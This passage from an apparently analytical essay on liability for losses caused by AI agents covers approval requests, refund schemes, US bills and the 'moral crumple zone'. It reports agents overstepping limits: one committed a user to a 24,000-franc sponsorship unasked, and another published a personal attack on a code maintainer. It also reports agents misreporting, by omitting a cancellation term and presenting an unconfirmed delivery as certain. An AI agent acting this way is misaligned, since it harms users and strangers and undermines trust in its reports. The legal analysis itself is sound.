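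An invented example shows how the principle works. Users of an AI agent approve 1,000 requests, one of which is false and costs the user who approves it £2,000. Checking each request for about two minutes would take £500 worth of users' time in total and prevent 30 per cent of the loss on average, saving £600. The provider could run an automatic check that costs £100 and prevents 80 per cent of the loss, saving £1,600.

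| Who checks | Cost of checking | Average loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Users only | £500 | £1,400 | £1,900 |
| Provider only | £100 | £400 | £500 |
| Both | £600 | £280 | £880 |

Users' checks are worth their cost only if the provider runs no check. Once the provider runs its check, users would spend £500 to save £120, and even catching every error the provider missed would save them only £400.

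If the law leaves the whole loss with users, they have a reason to check, but the provider gains nothing by spending £100 on its own check. The total cost is then £1,900 instead of £500. Users would be willing to pay the provider to run its check, but they cannot easily compare how often rival agents mislead people. The provider has a financial reason to run the check once it bears more than £125 of the £2,000 loss, because preventing 80 per cent of £125 saves £100.

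Different numbers give different answers:

- If the false request costs £10,000, the provider's check leaves an average loss of £2,000, and users save £600 by spending £500. Both should check. The turning point is a loss of about £8,300.
- If a clearer request lets users check in a fifth of the time, they spend £100 to save £120, so again both should check.
- If the false request is always one of the 20 largest, users can check just those for £10 and still save £120.
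- If the important fact is something only the user knows, such as a price she agreed by telephone, the provider's check might cost £300 and prevent only 10 per cent of the loss. It would not be worth running, and users would be the cheapest preventers.
- If users catch only 13.6 per cent of false requests, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, their checks save £272 for £500. They are then not worth making even if the provider does nothing.

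A court will rarely have figures like these. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier test, which asks which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. For a misleading approval request, that party is usually the provider, because it can study errors across all its users, while each user sees only her own.

### Fault, insurance and consent

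A fault rule makes a company pay only if it was careless. According to Lawfare, American courts treat a breach of a safety law or an industry standard as strong evidence of carelessness. In the example, a provider that skipped the £100 check would probably have to pay the £2,000. A provider that ran the check would owe nothing when a false request got through, so users would bear the remaining £400.

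This seems fair to careful companies, but it gives them little reason to look for a better check than the standard one. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm others.

Another approach is to spread the loss. In a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public through its prices. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) think his reasoning applies to most AI companies too. The provider in the example could cover its check and the remaining losses by charging 50p for each approval, which is much easier to bear than an unexpected loss of £2,000. But insurance works best when losses occur independently,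 and one faulty software update could mislead thousands of users on the same day.

The remaining principle is to hold people to what they approved, as *Philipp* does when a bank follows a customer's clear instruction. This is less convincing when the company relying on the approval also supplied the false information. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google had argued that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own business activity. Providers of AI agents are likely to rely on the same defences, although the case was not about approval.

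### Refund the user first

A payment made by an AI agent can involve an AI provider, a payment app, a bank, a merchant and several suppliers of data. The law firm Ashfords warns in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that each may call itself a mere technical intermediary, leaving the user with no firm that accepts responsibility. A rule requiring one firm to refund the user and then recover the money from the others would solve this problem.

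Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might copy the refund rules for authorised push payment (APP) scams, which split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. It also warns that payment firms could face very large bills, because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

An equal split between banks would suit version A of the workshop case, where a criminal used a bank account, but not version B. In version B, neither bank could have known that the agent had left out the cancellation term, and the receiving bank's customer was an honest merchant. If each bank paid £2,000, the provider would still have no reason to improve its summaries. The banks' cheapest response might be to refuse all payments from agents.

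The provider or developer therefore needs to bear a share. Fixing that share for every claim would avoid arguments about fault but charge careful companies as much as careless ones. Another option is to let the injured person choose whom to sue. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer. It would also allow joint and several liability, so the victim could recover the whole loss from any liable company in the supply chain, and that company would then have to pursue the others for their shares. But the victim would still have to show that the model was defective, which takes far longer than getting a bank refund.

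It also matters which company made the mistake. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model may never see the approval screen that another company builds around it. In version D, the mistake was a display that hid open orders, and the provider could have fixed the display without changing the model.

Some lawyers would leave the division of losses to contracts. Freshfields advises payment firms to agree with agent developers on how to share the risk while the rules remain uncertain. Ashfords recommends that the contracts also specify who checks the agent's authority, when the agent must stop and who keeps the records. Nguyen and colleagues also regard the split between a model's developer and the company that deploys it as mainly a contractual matter, because both are usually corporations that can negotiate.

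Contracts can divide a loss between companies, but they do not give the user a right to be paid. A small provider may have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cancel contracts that make other parties cover a frontier developer's liability, and would exempt end users from liability. The bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help someone who had lost £4,000.

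### Pay only for breaking a set duty

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a list of duties for companies that build agents:

- Before an action that is irreversible, financially significant, legally important or likely to affect other people, the agent must describe it and obtain confirmation.
- When the agent makes a recommendation, the interface must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
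- During long tasks, the agent must regularly check that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The company that controls the logs must keep records of instructions, actions and approvals in a form that reveals any tampering.

If the company's records are missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing information would count against the company, or require the company to disprove the claim. This would help the workshop owner in version C, whose case depends on a log she does not control.

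One of Yao's cases involves Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay this, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would consider holding the company behind the agent liable if it had set no spending limit and required no confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend, he might share the fault.

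These duties fit the Davos case better than they fit version B, where the agent asked and the owner approved. A duty to describe an action helps the owner only if the description must include the facts that matter. The duties apply more easily to version C, because the agent presented a delivery as certain after finding no evidence of it. Yao compares hiding uncertainty in this way to negligent misrepresentation.

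As in Singapore's scheme for phishing losses, a company that completes the list has no further financial reason to improve. A US Senate bill from 2025, the AI LEAD Act, uses a more open test. In the text published by congress.wiki, a person claiming that an AI system's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The £100 check in the example looks like such an alternative, but the claimant has to prove this, mostly with evidence that the developer holds.

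*Resourced Authority* (2026) would reward companies for accepting limits on their agents. While an agent stayed within limits approved by the affected community, the company's liability could not exceed a bond it had posted in advance. Outside those limits, its liability would be uncapped. The bond would have to be large enough to make checking worthwhile for the company. In the worked example, if liability were capped at £100, the provider would have to spend £100 on its check to save £80.

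### Leave approved actions with the user

Providers have the most obvious interest in this rule, and their terms often favour it. It also serves the public by keeping software cheap, avoiding disputes over small sums and leaving decisions with the person who knows her own business. Ashfords warns that making the provider responsible for every unexpected result could make useful automation uneconomic, though it also thinks few people would trust agents if users bore the risk of every permitted payment.

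Recent scholarship mostly opposes a broad version of the rule. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that people cannot realistically review each step when agents make hundreds of decisions in a row. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding a person liable for harm she could not practically have prevented deters nothing and may seem unfair. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a developer whose design hides the agent's actions from the user should not escape liability on the ground that the user failed to intervene.

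A narrower proposal is much easier to defend. If the owner in version B had approved a request that plainly described the £4,000 deposit as non-refundable, then changed her mind, she should bear the loss. The provider would have described the choice accurately, and she knew better than the provider how likely she was to cancel.

*How to Count AIs* also proposes that people run capable agents through special companies, called A-corps, so that they risk only the value of their stake. This would protect the workshop owner from ruin, but an A-corp with few assets might be unable to compensate anyone else who was harmed. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject legal personality for AI systems themselves and insist that liability must ultimately rest with people or organisations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026).

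### Bills in the US Congress

The Trump administration favours lawsuits over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But existing law may not make them liable. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "yet no one could be liable".

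Members of Congress have drafted several liability rules for AI developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is a fault rule for one kind of harm. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue.

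The SAFE AI Act, whose discussion draft appeared on 2 December 2026, also focuses on third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a clause that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and its only Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

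It makes sense to start with third parties because they neither chose the agent nor approved what it did. But the workshop owner is the agent's user, so the clause would not clearly cover her losses in versions A to C. It might help her customers in version D if the agent harmed them by deleting their records. The developer could argue that the deletion was not "unintended" because the owner had approved it. If a court accepted that argument, a misleading approval request could protect the developer even from claims by people who never saw it. Congress could prevent this by specifying that approval counts only for what the request accurately described.

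The usual objection to strict liability (liability without fault) is that it would discourage innovation. A 2024 commentary from LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is a good answer when developers can charge for the benefits of their products, but if most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay, a developer might withhold a system that would do more good than harm.

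The withdrawal of the EU's AI liability directive has led to calls for a replacement. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the case for one with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human, even one with little control over the outcome, and that this protects the system and its makers.

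One of her examples is an air crash caused mainly by how the pilots and the automation worked together. No certification process covered that interaction, and the autopilot had not failed in any way its certification recognised, so "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which quotes this passage, applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, people blame the nurse for missing it. The workshop owner is in a similar position because the record shows that she approved the app's request.

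Nguyen and colleagues tested part of this argument with 199 American mock jurors. Each read two invented cases involving generative AI and divided the fault between the victim, the system's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

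In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of the AI's share of the blame. That figure overstates the effect, because many participants may have increased everyone else's share in proportion. With this taken into account, blame still moved towards the user or the victim in 27 per cent of answers.

One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI could not be blamed, the same participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. Under the second split, the workshop owner, who is both user and victim, would bear 70 per cent of a £4,000 loss and recover £1,200. She would have recovered £2,200 if the company had taken on the AI's whole share. The experiment suggests that barring blame of the AI does not automatically shift its share to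 the company, but it only modestly supports Elish because real jurors hear evidence and discuss it with one another.

The researchers suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help victims collect compensation. It could also make a user pay a stranger's entire loss if a court decided she had approved a request carelessly, which is the outcome Elish warned about. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would instead place strict liability on the people who configure an agent, so that a company could not use the agent's apparent autonomy as a defence. This might include an ordinary user who changes the settings, so the rule would need to define carefully who counts as configuring an agent.

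The reply to Elish is that users must still have some reason to check what they approve. A user who can always pass the loss to the provider may approve anything, including requests with errors that only the user could spot. Some people also deserve the blame they receive. In *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 US case that Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned their existence. The lawyers had a professional duty to check the decisions and could easily have done so.

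A user can have a reason to check what she approves without bearing the whole loss. She could bear a small fixed part of it, or lose her refund only if she ignored a specific warning. The UK refund rules for APP scams do both, and there was no clear sign of widespread carelessness in their first year, although few customers knew about the rules. A fixed deduction would give the user in the worked example little reason to check, because no sensible user would spend £500 on checks to reduce the risk of losing £100. A rule about specific warnings is more promising because she would have to be careful only when the app had given her something to check.

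### Where the comparison with payments breaks down

Banks could divide refunds equally because they already belonged to a payment system with common rules, which a regulator could change for all of them at once. Providers of AI agents have no such shared system. If an agent makes payments, its provider could use the system of the banks and card networks that handle them. But in version D, there is no second firm to share the cost and no established way to issue a refund, so an instruction to "settle among yourselves" would have no effect.

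The owner's lost records are also harder to value than a stolen payment, which has an exact amount. She could add up the hours it takes to re-enter them, but she couldn't easily estimate the orders she will lose because she has forgotten what a customer wanted. If the provider kept a copy, restoring the records would be better than compensation, and a sensible scheme might require that first.

The comparison is weakest when an agent harms somebody other than its user. Yao discusses a software maintainer who rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent in February 2026. The agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him, and the person running it did not review the post first. Refunding the user would not help in this case, because the maintainer suffered the harm. Protecting the user from liability could even make matters worse, because someone who approves an attack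 on a stranger may have nothing to lose, whereas a deceived bank customer usually has her own money at stake and some reason to be careful. Users should therefore keep more responsibility for harm to others than for their own losses, at least when the approval request described the action accurately.

The case for making the provider pay is in one respect stronger than the case for making banks pay. The provider controls the app that displayed the false statement and can protect every user with one correction, while a bank cannot stop a fraudster from lying to its customer on the telephone.

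That control also creates a conflict of interest. An AI provider may have to decide whether its own product misled a user, based on logs that only the provider can read, and many users will have no ombudsman. A bank deciding a scam claim also has a financial reason to refuse it, but the bank usually did not deceive the customer, and she can complain to an ombudsman. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends relying on the system's records rather than the agent's later account. Someone independent of the provider would still need access to those records. Ashfords notes that they may reveal a person's spending habits, business relationships or financial difficulties, and a user would have to let the independent reviewer read them to get her money back.
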